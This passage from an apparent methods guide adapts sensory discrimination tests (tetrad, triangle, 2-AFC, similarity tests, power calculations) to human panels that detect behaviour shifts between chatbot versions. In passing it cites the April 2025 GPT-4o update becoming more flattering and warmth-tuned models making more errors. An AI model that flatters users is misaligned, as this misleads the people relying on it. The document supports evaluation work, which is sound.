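| 2-AFC | Yes | 50% | 64% | 76% | 92% |
| 3-AFC | Yes | 33% | 48% | 63% | 87% |
| Duo-trio | No | 50% | 52% | 58% | 75% |
| Tetrad | No | 33% | 38% | 49% | 78% |
| Triangle | No | 33% | 36% | 42% | 60% |

The raw percentages of correct answers are misleading without the guessing rates. At a d-prime of 1, assessors are right more often in the duo-trio test than in the tetrad test, but they beat guessing by only 8 percentage points in the duo-trio, compared with 16 in the tetrad.

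Testers use the formulas in reverse to estimate d-prime from a panel's score. If assessors are right on 60 percent of trials, d-prime is about 0.36 in a 2-AFC test but 1.12 in a duo-trio test, so a percentage correct means little unless the tester also reports the method. Scores below the guessing rate count as a d-prime of zero, which makes small panels look more perceptive than they are. For example, when 30 tetrad trials compare two identical versions, assessors will get 11 or more right about 40 percent of the time, and even 11 gives an estimate of 0.43. An estimate of d-prime therefore needs a confidence interval.

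A same-different test requires estimates of both $d'$ and each assessor's threshold, $\tau$, because assessors say "different" only when the gap between two impressions exceeds that threshold. If $d'$ is 1, an assessor with a threshold of 1 will say "different" for 58 percent of pairs with one response from each version and 48 percent of pairs from a single version. With a threshold of 2, those figures fall to 26 and 16 percent. Without the single-version pairs, a cautious assessor would look much less perceptive than a bold one with the same $d'$.

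Each company has to decide how large a d-prime matters to its business. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis—Tetrad Test* (2024) says there is no consensus, but suggests that a company averse to risk might call anything up to 0.5 small and anything above 1 large. A more tolerant company might use limits of 1 and 1.5. ASTM based these figures on input from researchers who use d-prime in discrimination testing, and they may not suit chatbots. To set its own limits, a developer could start by running the test on past updates that users complained about and on others that they didn't.

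### Why it helps to know what to look for

The triangle and 3-AFC tests can use the same three samples. At a d-prime of 1, assessors will be right 63 percent of the time in the 3-AFC test, where they know which attribute to look for, and 42 percent of the time in the triangle test, where they don't. Their perception is equally good in both tests, so the difference comes from the decision rule.

An assessor might rate two responses from the earlier version 2 and 5 for warmth, and one from the later version 6. In a 3-AFC test, where the task is to pick the warmest response, the assessor correctly picks the 6. But when the task is to pick the odd one out, as in a triangle test, the assessor wrongly picks the earlier version's unusually cool response, the 2, because the 5 and 6 are closer together.

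Sensory scientists puzzled for years over why people who seemed unable to tell products apart in a triangle test could do so when asked for the strongest sample. The Dutch psychologist Jan Frijters attributed this to the difference in task in "The Paradox of Discriminatory Nondiscriminators Resolved". In a later experiment, reported in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics* (1980), he had 18 employees of a poultry research institute sniff paper strips dipped in a fragrance chemical. They smelled three strips at a time, some of a standard strength and some stronger or weaker. On separate occasions, they had to name the odd strip, the strongest or the weakest.

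Averaged over the six concentrations, assessors were right 47 percent of the time when looking for the odd strip and 65 percent when looking for the strongest or weakest. After conversion to d-prime, the results were nearly the same. A tenfold increase in concentration raised d-prime by 3.90 under the "odd" instruction and by 3.56 under the "strongest" and "weakest" instructions, a difference well within chance. The experiment had too few data points to rule out a 25 percent gap between those figures, but the result is good evidence that most of the difference in scores came from the task.

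An unnamed difference is especially hard to detect when it is small. At a d-prime of 0.2, assessors are right 39.1 percent of the time in a 3-AFC test and 33.7 percent in a triangle test, against 33.3 percent for guessing. A rule based only on distance gives the same score whether the later version is warmer or cooler by a given amount. The curve relating the score to d-prime is therefore flat at zero, and the score barely rises until the difference is fairly large. The duo-trio and tetrad tests have the same problem, so a panel that doesn't know what to look for is unlikely to find a subtle change with any of the three.

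### The guessing model

There is an older and simpler way to interpret a score. Suppose that some assessors are "discriminators", who always perceive the difference and answer correctly, and everyone else guesses. If $p_g$ is the guessing rate and $p_d$ the share of discriminators, the chance of a correct answer is

$$p_c = p_g + p_d\,(1 - p_g)$$

About 24 percent of the assessors in a tetrad panel that is right 49 percent of the time would then be discriminators. That percentage is easier to explain to a manager than a d-prime of 1, which may be why ASTM's tetrad standard still lets testers plan with either measure.

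The share of discriminators depends on the test. At a d-prime of 1, the formula gives 13 percent discriminators for a triangle test, 16 percent for a duo-trio, 24 percent for a tetrad, 45 percent for a 3-AFC and 52 percent for a 2-AFC. The panel is equally sensitive in every case, so these can't all be the share of people who perceive the difference. Christensen calls the assumption behind the model almost always unreasonable, because real people are sometimes right and sometimes wrong about the same pair of products. One can still treat $p_d$ as the probability that a given trial produces real discrimination, but the figure applies only to the test that produced it.

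With language models, something like the guessing model could still be true across prompts. If tuning made the later version refuse certain requests that the earlier one answered, any reader would get those trials right. On prompts where nothing changed, everybody would be guessing. A tetrad score of 49 percent could therefore mean a d-prime of 1 on every prompt, or an obvious difference on 24 percent of prompts and none on the rest. Telling these cases apart requires a separate score for each prompt, with enough trials on each. The difference matters because a developer might accept a slight change of tone everywhere but not a blatant one in medical answers.

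### Several attributes at once

So far, each impression has been a single number. But responses differ in many attributes, such as warmth, length and hedging, and tuning may change several of them together. In *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models*, Greengard, Hong and colleagues (2026) use a version of Thurstone's model in which each impression is a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. Noise can shift the point along any dimension, and assessors compare distances between points. In a triangle test, they still find the closest pair and pick the remaining response.

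If both versions have the same noise, the effect of tuning on a duo-trio score comes down to one number:

$$r = (\mu_{\text{later}} - \mu_{\text{earlier}})^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mu_{\text{later}} - \mu_{\text{earlier}})$$

Each $\mu$ is a list of averages, one for each attribute, and $\Sigma$ describes how large the noise is on each attribute and how it is correlated between them. The square root of $r$ is the equivalent of d-prime for several attributes at once. When the noise on different attributes is independent, $r$ is the sum of the squared d-primes. For example, a d-prime of 0.6 for warmth and 0.8 for concision gives an $r$ of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the overall distance is also 1. Several modest changes can therefore combine into a difference that is easier to notice than any one of them.

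The number of attributes also matters, because each one adds noise even if tuning didn't change it. Under the formula, duo-trio assessors facing an overall distance of 1 have a 58 percent chance of being right with one attribute, 57 percent with two and 53 percent with ten. A tester who looked up 53 percent in the ordinary one-attribute table would conclude that d-prime was about 0.6. Texts can vary in far more ways than a soft drink, so d-prime from a test with no named attribute is likely to understate the real distance.

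When the two versions have equal noise, tuning again affects a triangle score only through $r$. If the noise differs, the calculation needs more inputs, and researchers have often relied on slow simulation. Greengard and colleagues trained small neural networks to supply the probabilities for two or three dimensions. On 6,000 trials from one participant in a color vision study, their method fitted the model in 0.30 seconds, compared with 44 minutes for the usual simulation. They note that the same mathematical reduction works for tetrad and same-different tests, though they didn't build those versions. Faster computation doesn't remove the main obstacle for text, which is that nobody knows how many dimensions readers use or how noisy each one is.

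### A tetrad test for text

The tetrad is a sensible default for a panel that doesn't know what changed. Its instructions don't tell assessors what difference to look for, and it is much more sensitive than a triangle test. At a d-prime of 1, a triangle panel needs about three times as many trials as a tetrad panel to estimate the difference equally well. The following procedure adapts ASTM's standard for physical products to text. The adaptation is based on reasoning, not trials, so a developer should pilot it first.

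1. Draw one prompt from the chosen set.
2. Generate two new responses from each version, with the same settings. Never show two copies of one response.
3. Remove cues that identify a version without being part of its behavior, such as the model's name, a stated training date or an error left by the collection software. Display all four responses in the same font and width. Leave in headings, emoji and length, because tuning may have changed them.
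4. Label the responses with random codes and arrange them in one of six orders: AABB, BBAA, ABAB, BABA, ABBA or BAAB, where A and B stand for the versions. Use each order equally often and assign them at random.
5. Ask the assessor to read all four in the order given and then sort them into two groups of two based on similarity. Allow rereading.
6. Require an answer. An assessor who sees no difference should pair the responses at random, and can say so in a comment box.
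7. Count the answer as correct if each pair came from one version. Don't reveal the result until the whole test is over.

The six orders protect the results against assessors' habits. An assessor who always pairs the first two responses and the last two will be right only for AABB and BBAA, or one third of the time, the same as guessing. Position affected choices when Frijters gave people three identical strips and asked which smelled strongest. They chose the first 43 percent of the time and the last only 20 percent, because their noses adapted. Readers don't adapt in that way, but they may well read the fourth response less carefully than the first.

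The tester shouldn't ask in the same session which pair the assessor prefers, or how different the pairs are, because according to ASTM, the choice the assessor has just made may bias the answers. Assessors can comment on the reason for their choice, and if the panel finds a difference, those comments may be the most useful part of the form.

The wording of the instruction also matters. ASTM insists that assessors sort the four samples into two pairs, not look for the two most similar samples. If the impressions are 1, 4, 5 and 8, sorting puts 1 with 4 and 5 with 8, while looking for the closest pair gives 4 and 5. In *How task instructions affect performance on the unspecified tetrad test*, Castura, King and Phipps (2018) showed color swatches spaced this way to 1,857 untrained assessors to check what people do. About 90 to 95 percent understood the recommended instruction. Some of the rest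 systematically misread it, which would lead to a slight underestimate of d-prime.

An experiment at the University of Tennessee went the other way. Burns and Luckett gave 229 volunteers two kinds of Greek yogurt that differed in fat content, along with one of three instructions. Among those told to sort the samples into groups, 27 of 76 were right, for a d-prime of 0.35. Among those told to pick the most similar two, 39 of 78 were right, for a d-prime of 1.02. This doesn't fit the theory well, but the difference between the instructions could have been chance (p = 0.083). Grouping the volunteers by the strategy they said they had used did give a significant difference, but they chose their own strategies and reported them only afterwards. The study is a good reason to demonstrate the task before the test, perhaps with color swatches, so that everyone does the same thing, but one yogurt study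 isn't enough reason to abandon the standard wording.

### Why texts are harder than food

Two spoonfuls from one well-mixed pot of yogurt are practically identical, so the noise in a food test comes mostly from the taster. Two responses from one version are different texts. In a text test, d-prime therefore measures the shift against both kinds of variation:

$$d'_{\text{text}} = \frac{\mu_{\text{later}} - \mu_{\text{earlier}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{reading}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{sampling}}^2}}$$

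If tuning raises average warmth by one point, and the responses' warmth and the assessors' noise each have a standard deviation of one point, d-prime is 0.71. Halving the assessors' noise through training raises it to 0.89. Even with perfect assessors it could not exceed 1, because the responses vary. Sampling at a higher temperature also lowers d-prime for the same tuning. Users see that variation too, so the lower value isn't exactly an error. But a d-prime for texts applies only to particular sampling settings and isn't comparable with one for biscuits.

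The formulas require equal noise for both versions, so they can mislead if tuning makes responses less varied. In an extreme case, responses differ only in warmth and both versions have the same average, but the earlier version's responses vary and the later version's are all alike. The two later responses then sit together at the average. Half the time, both earlier responses fall on the same side of them, and sorting by similarity gives the correct pairs. Assessors would be right 50 percent of the time, which the tester would report as a d-prime of about 1. The panel would have detected a real change in behavior, but the d-prime would wrongly imply a difference in average warmth. A same-version control with pairs from each version would reveal the problem, because assessors would rate the later version's responses as unusually similar. In a 2-AFC test on warmth, assessors would stay at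 the guessing rate of 50 percent.

Assessors can also sort by content instead of by version. If two travel plans are for Lisbon and two for Porto, most people will pair them by city. As long as the choice of city is unrelated to the version, this adds no bias, but assessors will do no better than chance on those trials. If they sort by content on half the trials, and d-prime is 1 on the others, the panel will be right 41 percent of the time instead of 49, and the estimated d-prime will fall to about 0.7.

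Assessors are less likely to sort responses by subject matter if the prompts leave less room for different content, such as a question with one right answer or a paragraph to rewrite. These prompts also narrow what the panel can show, because tuning may affect open-ended writing most. Generating many responses and keeping only those with matching content, such as the same suggested city, may leave a sample that isn't typical of either version. The tester could instead tell assessors to sort by manner and ignore the subject matter. That instruction partly reveals the attribute being studied, so the panel would no longer fairly test whether the versions differ in any way. This is probably a good trade for a study of tone.

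Four responses are also a lot to remember. At 250 words each, they take about four minutes to read, and by the end assessors may have forgotten some of the first. *A large-scale experimental comparison of the tetrad and triangle tests in children* (Garcia and Ennis, 2012) tested a group that might be expected to struggle with a fourth sample. D-prime was smaller in the tetrad than in the triangle, but the tetrad was still the more powerful test. According to the formulas for the two tests, a tetrad at a d-prime of 0.7 has the same chance of success as a triangle at 1. The guessing rate is also the same, so the tetrad keeps its advantage unless the extra sample reduces d-prime by about 30 percent. It is unknown whether four pages of legal advice would reduce it that much. Showing the responses side by side should reduce the memory load, since readers can return to the first one without the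 aftertaste that tasters have to deal with.

Assessors also learn during the session. If the later version often ends with a question, an assessor may notice this in the third set of responses and sort by it from then on, without ever learning which version is which. The assessor's score then rises, and the estimated d-prime averages over two different tasks, sorting without the cue and sorting with it. An assessor who has found a reliable cue may also stop looking for other differences. ASTM similarly warns that showing assessors a particular taint beforehand makes them more sensitive to it but may distract them from other differences.

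As a precaution, the tester can report scores for the first few sets separately from later ones. If the comments keep mentioning the closing question, the tester can delete closing questions from all the responses and repeat the test with other assessors. A score that falls to the guessing rate suggests that the question was most of what people had noticed. If the score stays high, the panel has noticed something else as well.

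### When a triangle or 2-AFC test is better

The triangle test suits long responses, where the benefit of a fourth response wouldn't justify the extra reading. But the tester should rephrase the usual question. Frijters pointed out that asking for the odd one out is strange when people often find all three samples different, and suggested asking which two are most similar. That advice fits texts even better than smells. The duo-trio test is less suitable. It also takes three responses, but it is slightly less precise at a d-prime of 1 and relies on a single reference, which might be an unusual response for its version.

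When the tester already suspects a particular change, a 2-AFC test is usually the best choice. It takes half as much reading as a tetrad, and at a d-prime of 1 each trial gives almost as precise an estimate. Assessors who only have to say which response has the warmer tone can ignore which city each one recommends. The tester doesn't need to know the direction of the change, because if assessors call the tuned version warmer much less than half the time, it has become cooler. If the direction is unknown, the statistical test should be two-sided from the start.

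A tetrad can also name the attribute, so that assessors pick, for example, the two warmest of four responses. Guessers are right one time in six, and assessors with a d-prime of 1 are right 46 percent of the time. This test has a slight theoretical advantage over the 2-AFC, but some sensory scientists have advised against it because more samples mean more noise. *Reconsidering the Specified Tetrad Test* (2013) disputes that advice based on a large experiment. With texts, twice the reading is still a lot of extra work for a slight gain.

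A 2-AFC test can miss any difference except in the attribute assessors are asked to compare. In April 2025, a panel comparing the two versions of GPT-4o for concision might have found no difference, no matter how much more flattering the new version had become. OpenAI's testers felt only that something was slightly off, so they would have needed a tetrad test. If their comments had then pointed to flattery, OpenAI could have run a 2-AFC test on which response flatters the user more. That second test would need new responses, because the difference assessors found in the first batch may have been a quirk of that batch.

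## How many assessors and prompts a test needs

Each tetrad trial on 250-word responses takes an assessor about four minutes, so a developer will want to run as few as possible. The number needed depends mostly on how large a shift the panel has to detect. It also depends on how the developer spreads the trials over assessors, prompts and responses, which can matter as much as the total number of trials.

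### One exact calculation

An assessor who guesses in a tetrad test has a one in three chance of being right. If the trials are independent, the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution, so the tester can calculate both error risks exactly.

Suppose 30 assessors do one trial each, and the tester accepts a 5 percent risk of a false positive. If nobody can tell the versions apart, the panel will still get 14 or more right 9.0 percent of the time and 15 or more right 4.3 percent of the time, so the threshold is 15. The UN food agency (FAO)'s table *Triangle Test for Difference* gives the same threshold, because triangle and tetrad tests have the same guessing rate. The threshold is 17 for a risk of 1 percent and 19 for 0.1 percent.

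If the true d-prime is 1.25, an assessor is right 56.6 percent of the time. Power is the chance of reaching the threshold:

$$\text{power} = \sum_{k=15}^{30} \binom{30}{k}\,(0.566)^k\,(0.434)^{30-k} = 0.82$$

The panel would miss a shift of this size about 18 percent of the time.

Adding a 31st assessor lowers the power. Guessers would get 15 or more of 31 right 5.9 percent of the time, so the threshold has to rise to 16, which reduces power to 77 percent and the false-positive risk to 2.7 percent. The same thing happens in larger tests. For a triangle test at a d-prime of 0.9, Christensen finds that 297 trials give 80 percent power and 300 trials only 77 percent. Power stays above 80 percent only from 318 trials on. A tester should therefore calculate power for several nearby sample sizes before choosing one, rather than add a few trials to be safe.

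### Small panels find large shifts

ASTM's tetrad standard lists how many assessors a test needs at several values of d-prime if each assessor does one trial. The figures below are for a 5 percent false-positive risk and 80 percent power, and the reading times assume four minutes per trial.

| d-prime | Chance of a right answer | Trials needed | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 727 | 48 hours |
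| 0.75 | 43% | 158 | 11 hours |
| 1.0 | 49% | 61 | 4 hours |
| 1.25 | 57% | 30 | 2 hours |
| 1.5 | 64% | 16 | 1 hour |

Halving the difference from a d-prime of 1 to 0.5 multiplies the number of trials a tetrad test needs by twelve, compared with four in many statistical tests. This is because the share of correct answers barely rises above chance until the difference is fairly large. The 61 trials that usually detect a d-prime of 1 would detect 0.5 only about 18 percent of the time. A change that experts describe as "slightly off" could easily be so small that an ordinary tetrad panel would probably miss it.

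A small panel that detects a small shift overestimates its size. With 61 trials, the threshold for detection is 27 right answers, which corresponds to a d-prime of 0.8. Any panel that reaches the threshold will estimate a d-prime of at least 0.8, even if the true value is 0.5. A developer who needs to know the size of a shift should estimate it from a second set of trials.

A triangle test needs far more trials than a 2-AFC test on the right attribute. By the usual approximation, a triangle test needs about 200 trials at a d-prime of 1 and roughly 2,700 at 0.5. A 2-AFC test needs only about 80 at a d-prime of 0.5, or 100 if the direction of the change is unknown. Ennis and Jesionka (2011) found that a tetrad test sometimes needs only a third of the triangle test's sample. They also explained why a larger sample can lower exact power.

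*Large sensory analysis of vegetables from conventional, organic and no-till practices* (Loustau, Lefer and Ducos, 2022) reports triangle tests taken by 942 untrained volunteers in 15 groups. Two of the groups had only 25 tasters each. One could clearly tell no-till from organic Oxheart tomatoes, with a p-value near zero. The other compared no-till and conventional Paola tomatoes, and the p-value was 0.46. The first result is convincing despite the small group, but the second is little evidence either way, because 25 triangle trials would detect a d-prime of 1 only about 20 percent of the time.

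### What repeated trials buy

ASTM advises testers to give each assessor only one trial if possible, and otherwise to give every assessor the same number. A food company can ask 61 employees to taste something once, but a developer with a dozen trained readers has to give each of them many trials.

Repeated trials by one assessor are worth less than the same number of trials by different people. An unusually perceptive assessor raises the score on every trial they do, and an unusually revealing prompt raises it for everyone who gets that prompt. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) analyzes this problem for psychology experiments in which a sample of people responds to a sample of items, such as words or faces. Variation between people averages out only as the number of people grows, and the same is true of items.

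Suppose $R$ assessors each do one trial on each of $P$ prompts. Let $r$ be the share of the variance in a single trial that comes from differences between assessors, and $p$ the share that comes from differences between prompts. Then

$$\frac{\text{variance of the average score}}{\text{variance of one trial}} = \frac{r}{R} + \frac{p}{P} + \frac{1 - r - p}{RP}$$

With 12 assessors, 20 prompts and shares of 0.1 each, this is 0.0083 + 0.0050 + 0.0033, or one sixtieth. The 240 trials therefore estimate the average score about as precisely as 60 independent ones would. Even a share of 0.1 means that, if assessors are right about half the time on average, their individual accuracies have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

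The shares are only an assumption here, and a developer would have to estimate them in a pilot. But the formula shows which changes to a design are likely to help:

| Design, with both shares at 0.1 | Trials | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 12 assessors, same 20 prompts | 240 | 60 |
| 12 assessors, 20 different prompts each | 240 | 83 |
| 24 assessors, 10 different prompts each | 240 | 126 |
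| 12 assessors, same 40 prompts | 480 | 80 |
| 24 assessors, same 20 prompts | 480 | 92 |

Giving every assessor different prompts raises the equivalent number from 60 to 83 without any extra reading. Judd and his co-authors point out that researchers often assume a test is more powerful when everybody responds to the same items. But with different prompts for each assessor, the tester can no longer score each prompt separately to see where the change is.

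With 12 assessors, a panel can't be worth more than 120 independent trials, however many prompts it uses. With 20 prompts, it can't be worth more than 200, however many assessors it has. Many psychologists seem to overlook the limit set by the number of items. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants and 12 items.

Choosing very similar prompts or assessors would lower the shares and so increase power, but the result would then apply only to prompts and readers of that sort.

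### Assessors who differ in sensitivity

Sensory scientists usually deal with differences between assessors by using a beta-binomial model. Each assessor has their own probability of being right, which comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Given that probability, the assessor's score is binomial. If everyone does $n$ trials and the average probability is $\mu$, the variance of one assessor's score is

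$$n\mu(1-\mu)\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\gamma\bigr]$$

The index $\gamma$ (gamma) measures how much assessors differ. At 0 they are all equally good, and at 1 each is either always right or always wrong. With 20 trials each and a gamma of 0.1, the bracket is 2.9, so 240 trials count as 240/2.9, or about 83. This matches the second row of the table, because a model that includes only differences between assessors assumes they share no prompts.

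The chance-corrected beta-binomial model keeps every assessor's probability of a correct answer at or above the guessing rate, since nobody should do worse than guessing in the long run. *Analyzing data using the chance-corrected beta-binomial model* (2019) notes that earlier work considered the uncertainty in the average score and in the differences between assessors only separately. With a dozen assessors, the estimates of both the average and the differences will be imprecise.

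Gamma depends on who is on the panel. *Sensory difference tests* (Angulo, Lee and O'Mahony, 2007) reports that a less sensitive and a more sensitive group of judges each had a gamma of zero in 2-AFC and 3-AFC tests, but gamma became significant when the groups were combined. In a further 2-AFC experiment, a warm-up raised the less sensitive group's performance, and combining the groups no longer made gamma significant. If the same is true of readers, a few practice trials before each session might make a mixed panel more uniform.

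*Replicated tetrad simulations for sensitivity quantification and panelist selection* (Castura, Ennis and Christensen) simulated panels of 10 to 20 people who did up to ten repetitions each. Gamma rarely exceeded 0.3, and adding repetitions increased power more than changing any other factor, which is encouraging for small panels. But the simulation had no equivalent of prompts, so a tester should use new prompts for additional repetitions where possible.

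Differences between assessors matter less when the question is whether the versions differ. If the versions are identical, every assessor, however perceptive, has the same one-in-three chance of answering correctly. Kunert and Meyners (1999), in *On the Triangle Test with Replications*, showed that all the trials are then independent, even with several per person, as long as the tester randomizes and runs the experiment properly, so the ordinary binomial threshold remains valid. For 240 trials, that threshold is 93 correct answers. At a d-prime of 1, a panel with the shares assumed above would reach it roughly 95 percent of the time, while a test with 60 independent trials would reach its own threshold about 80 percent of the time.

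Angulo and her co-authors warn that differences between judges make simple binomial analysis prone to false positives. These differences can't cause extra false positives in a properly randomized test of identical versions, but they can when the tester asks whether d-prime exceeds some minimum above zero. They also affect confidence intervals. If the panel gets 49 percent of 240 trials right, treating the trials as independent gives a 95 percent interval for d-prime of about 0.8 to 1.2. Counting them as 60 trials gives about 0.4 to 1.4. A developer might well release a model with a shift of 0.4 and hold back one with a shift of 1.4.

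### When everyone reads the same responses

Kunert and Meyners' result requires each assessor to get separate samples. Food companies usually meet this condition without trying, because each taster gets their own spoonful and a quirk in one sample affects only one person. A text study can easily break it by generating four responses to a prompt and showing the same four to the whole panel. A quirk in one response then affects every assessor, which can produce a false positive even if they all work alone and in good faith.

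Suppose the versions are identical, and the four responses happen to be 180, 200, 230 and 400 words long. Most readers would notice the very long one and pair it with the next longest. This pairing has a one in three chance of matching the versions. If it does, all 30 assessors are right, and the panel appears to have found an overwhelming difference. The false-positive risk is therefore 33 percent, not 5 percent, and using 300 assessors wouldn't lower it.

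Using more prompts helps less than one might expect. Suppose 12 assessors read the same 20 sets of responses, and each set has a chance oddity that leads everyone to sort it the same way. The panel will reach the threshold of 93 if the sorting happens to match the versions in at least 8 of the 20 sets, which has a probability of 34 percent. If assessors follow the oddity only half the time and guess otherwise, the probability is still about 19 percent.

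This is a version of the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, which Herbert Clark described in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) explains it with two experimenters who want to know whether people handle nouns or verbs better. Each picks a few nouns and verbs at random and tests them on many participants. They could get opposite results, both statistically significant, because each result depends on the words chosen. According to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), researchers make a similar mistake when they take a single generation as representative of a model's responses to a prompt.

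The simplest remedy is to generate new responses for every trial. With 12 assessors and 20 prompts, this takes 960 responses, or 24 from each version for each prompt. Such a design is often impractical in psychology, where Judd and colleagues note that the difficulty of finding enough separate faces or words can rule it out. A language model can easily generate 960 responses, and the assessors have no more to read than before. A few shared sets are still useful for checking whether assessors agree, but they shouldn't count toward the discrimination test.

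If a panel has already read shared responses, the tester can treat each response set as the unit of analysis, for example with a permutation test. This works like the one for the MMD, except that the tester leaves the assessors' sortings unchanged, randomly picks one of the three possible splits as the "right" one for each set, and recounts the right answers many times. The p-value is the share of recounts with at least as many right answers as the real count. With only one set, it can never be lower than 1/3, however many people took part. A p-value below 5 percent requires at least three sets, since 1/27 is 3.7 percent, and even then nearly everyone has to be right on all three.

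Another option is a mixed-effects model, such as a logistic regression that includes random variation between assessors, prompts and response sets. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which re-examines claims about language models' performance on arithmetic word problems, recommends these models and notes that psychologists and linguists adopted them because of Clark's fallacy. Mixed-effects models use all the data, but they can't estimate the variation between response sets well when there are few sets, so using new responses for each trial is more reliable.

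### Power in evaluations of generated text

Card and colleagues warned in 2020 that the typical human rating study of generated text was too small to detect the slight differences researchers were often looking for. Howcroft and Rieser argued in 2021 that the problem of low statistical power was even worse, because many studies treat the steps of a rating scale as equally spaced.

Practice since then has been mixed. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* cites a finding by Garces Arias and colleagues that researchers used statistical validation less and less in evaluations of generated text between 2022 and 2024. Some papers now report their power. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), about software that checks whether two legal sentences have the same meaning, used a script from Card and colleagues and reported a power of 0.33 for comparing its two best metrics. At that power, the comparison would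 miss a real difference of the assumed size about two times out of three. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) calculated in advance that five physicians would each need to rate at least 84 summaries of medical records for 80 percent power.

The most detailed recent analysis concerns preference votes. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, considers people who see responses from two models and choose the better one, with ties left out. If one model wins a share $0.5 + \delta$ of the votes, the number of votes needed for 90 percent power is about

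$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a win rate of 56 percent therefore takes about 731 votes. Lee applied this formula to Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare anonymous models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 votes, 17.6 percent had a win rate within 10 points of an even split. Lee says that such pairs need at least 500 votes, but the formula gives only 263 for a margin of exactly 10 points and reaches 500 at about 7. Even so, many of these comparisons probably had too few votes.

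Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin before planning the full study, but this gives only a rough estimate. With 50 votes, a win rate of 56 percent has a 95 percent interval from about 42 to 70 percent, so the pilot can't show whether the comparison needs 66 votes or thousands. A developer would do better to base the number of votes on the smallest shift that would affect the decision to release.

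Lee also shows that the best way to allocate votes depends on how the difference is distributed across types of prompt. If it is spread thinly over many types, no allocation substantially beats sampling the types in proportion to their use. If it is concentrated in a few, the tester can screen every type with a few votes and then use the rest on the most promising ones. Screening is attractive for a panel looking for unintended effects of tuning because such effects may well be concentrated. The final test needs new trials, though, since the tester chose those types partly because they scored well by chance.

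These figures don't apply directly to discrimination tests. Lee treats a near-zero margin as a sign of a subtle difference, but users can also split evenly over an obvious difference, such as a change in length. In that case, a million votes would show no preference, while a 2-AFC test on length might need only a couple of dozen trials.

### A null result and the similarity test

Lee emphasizes that an inconclusive comparison is not evidence that two models are equally good. Similarly, an inconclusive panel test is not evidence that two versions behave the same. Suppose assessors are right on 12 of 30 tetrad trials, well short of the threshold of 15. The tester can't conclude that the versions differ, but the 95 percent interval for the chance of a right answer runs from the guessing rate to 59 percent, and d-prime could be anything from zero to about 1.3. If the developer takes this result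 as proof that tuning changed nothing, using a smaller or more careless panel makes it easier to get a release approved.

To show that two versions are similar, the tester assumes that d-prime is at least as large as a limit the developer chose in advance, and rejects that assumption if few enough answers are right. This reverses the hypotheses of a difference test, in which the tester assumes that d-prime is zero and rejects that if enough answers are right. ASTM notes that companies usually set a smaller limit for important products and late-stage tests, which would include a nearly finished update to a widely used chatbot.

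For a 5 percent risk of wrongly declaring the versions similar and an 80 percent chance of correctly doing so, ASTM's standard requires 728 trials for a limit of 0.5, 163 for 0.75, 61 for 1, 28 for 1.25 and 17 for 1.5. Difference tests require almost the same numbers. With 61 trials and a limit of 1, the tester can declare the versions similar if assessors get 23 or fewer right, different if they get 27 or more right, and neither if they get 24 to 26 right.

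The 80 percent figure applies only if the versions are identical, which is unlikely after any tuning. If d-prime is really 0.5, still below the limit of 1, the 61-trial test has only about a 55 percent chance of establishing similarity. In Christensen's example of a 100-trial duo-trio test, where the limit is a 33 percent chance of perceiving a difference, power is 96 percent if the products are identical but 38 percent if the true chance is 20 percent. A developer who expects a small, acceptable shift should therefore calculate power for that shift and plan for many more trials.

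Repeated trials also cause more trouble here. Christensen warns that the ordinary binomial calculation may lead the tester to conclude similarity too readily, because assessors can differ in sensitivity when d-prime is at the limit. Kunert and Meyners' argument doesn't help, since it applies only if there is no difference at all. The tester should use the beta-binomial model or count the equivalent number of independent trials. On that basis, the 240 trials by 12 assessors would be barely enough for a d-prime limit of 1.

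A similarity test also averages over all prompts. Suppose tuning left the responses to 90 percent of prompts unchanged but changed the rest so obviously that every assessor answers correctly on them. The overall chance of a correct answer is then 40 percent, and the versions will still pass a 61-trial similarity test with a limit of 1 about 41 percent of the time. If the affected prompts include most of the medical questions, the developer needs a separate similarity test for medical questions.

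Assessors who aren't paying attention will guess, and in a similarity test guessing makes the two versions seem alike, which is the result the developer wants. The tester can check for this by mixing in some trials with a known difference, such as the earlier version against the same version instructed to be slightly warmer. If the panel can't detect that difference either, its failure to tell the earlier and later versions apart is no reason to release the update.

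## A shared vocabulary for tone, concision and refusal manner

A discrimination test can show that two versions of a model differ, but not how. Assessors' comments can help describe the difference, but if one assessor finds the later version "colder" and another finds it "more robotic", they may have noticed the same change or two different ones. They have to agree on what the words mean before anyone can count or average their judgments.

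An attribute is a single quality of a response, such as warmth or concision, that assessors can rate separately from how much they like the response. A lexicon is the agreed list of attributes, each with a definition and example responses. Anchors are the examples that fix points on an attribute's rating scale, usually its two ends.

### What makes a usable attribute

An attribute should cover only one quality. "Professional" is too broad because it can mean formal wording, a lack of emotion or correct information, and tuning could increase one of these while reducing another.

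The word should also contain no praise or blame. In *Classical Descriptive Analysis*, a textbook chapter on trained tasting panels, Heymann, King and Hopfer accept "green vegetable" as a term but not "yummy", because a panelist's opinion of the product is irrelevant. "Helpful" and "annoying" are unsuitable for the same reason. "Preachy" describes a real trait but is also a complaint. "Moral judgment" names the trait neutrally, so an assessor who approves of it and one who hates it can give the same rating.

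A high warmth rating isn't always a good sign. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tuned five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points.

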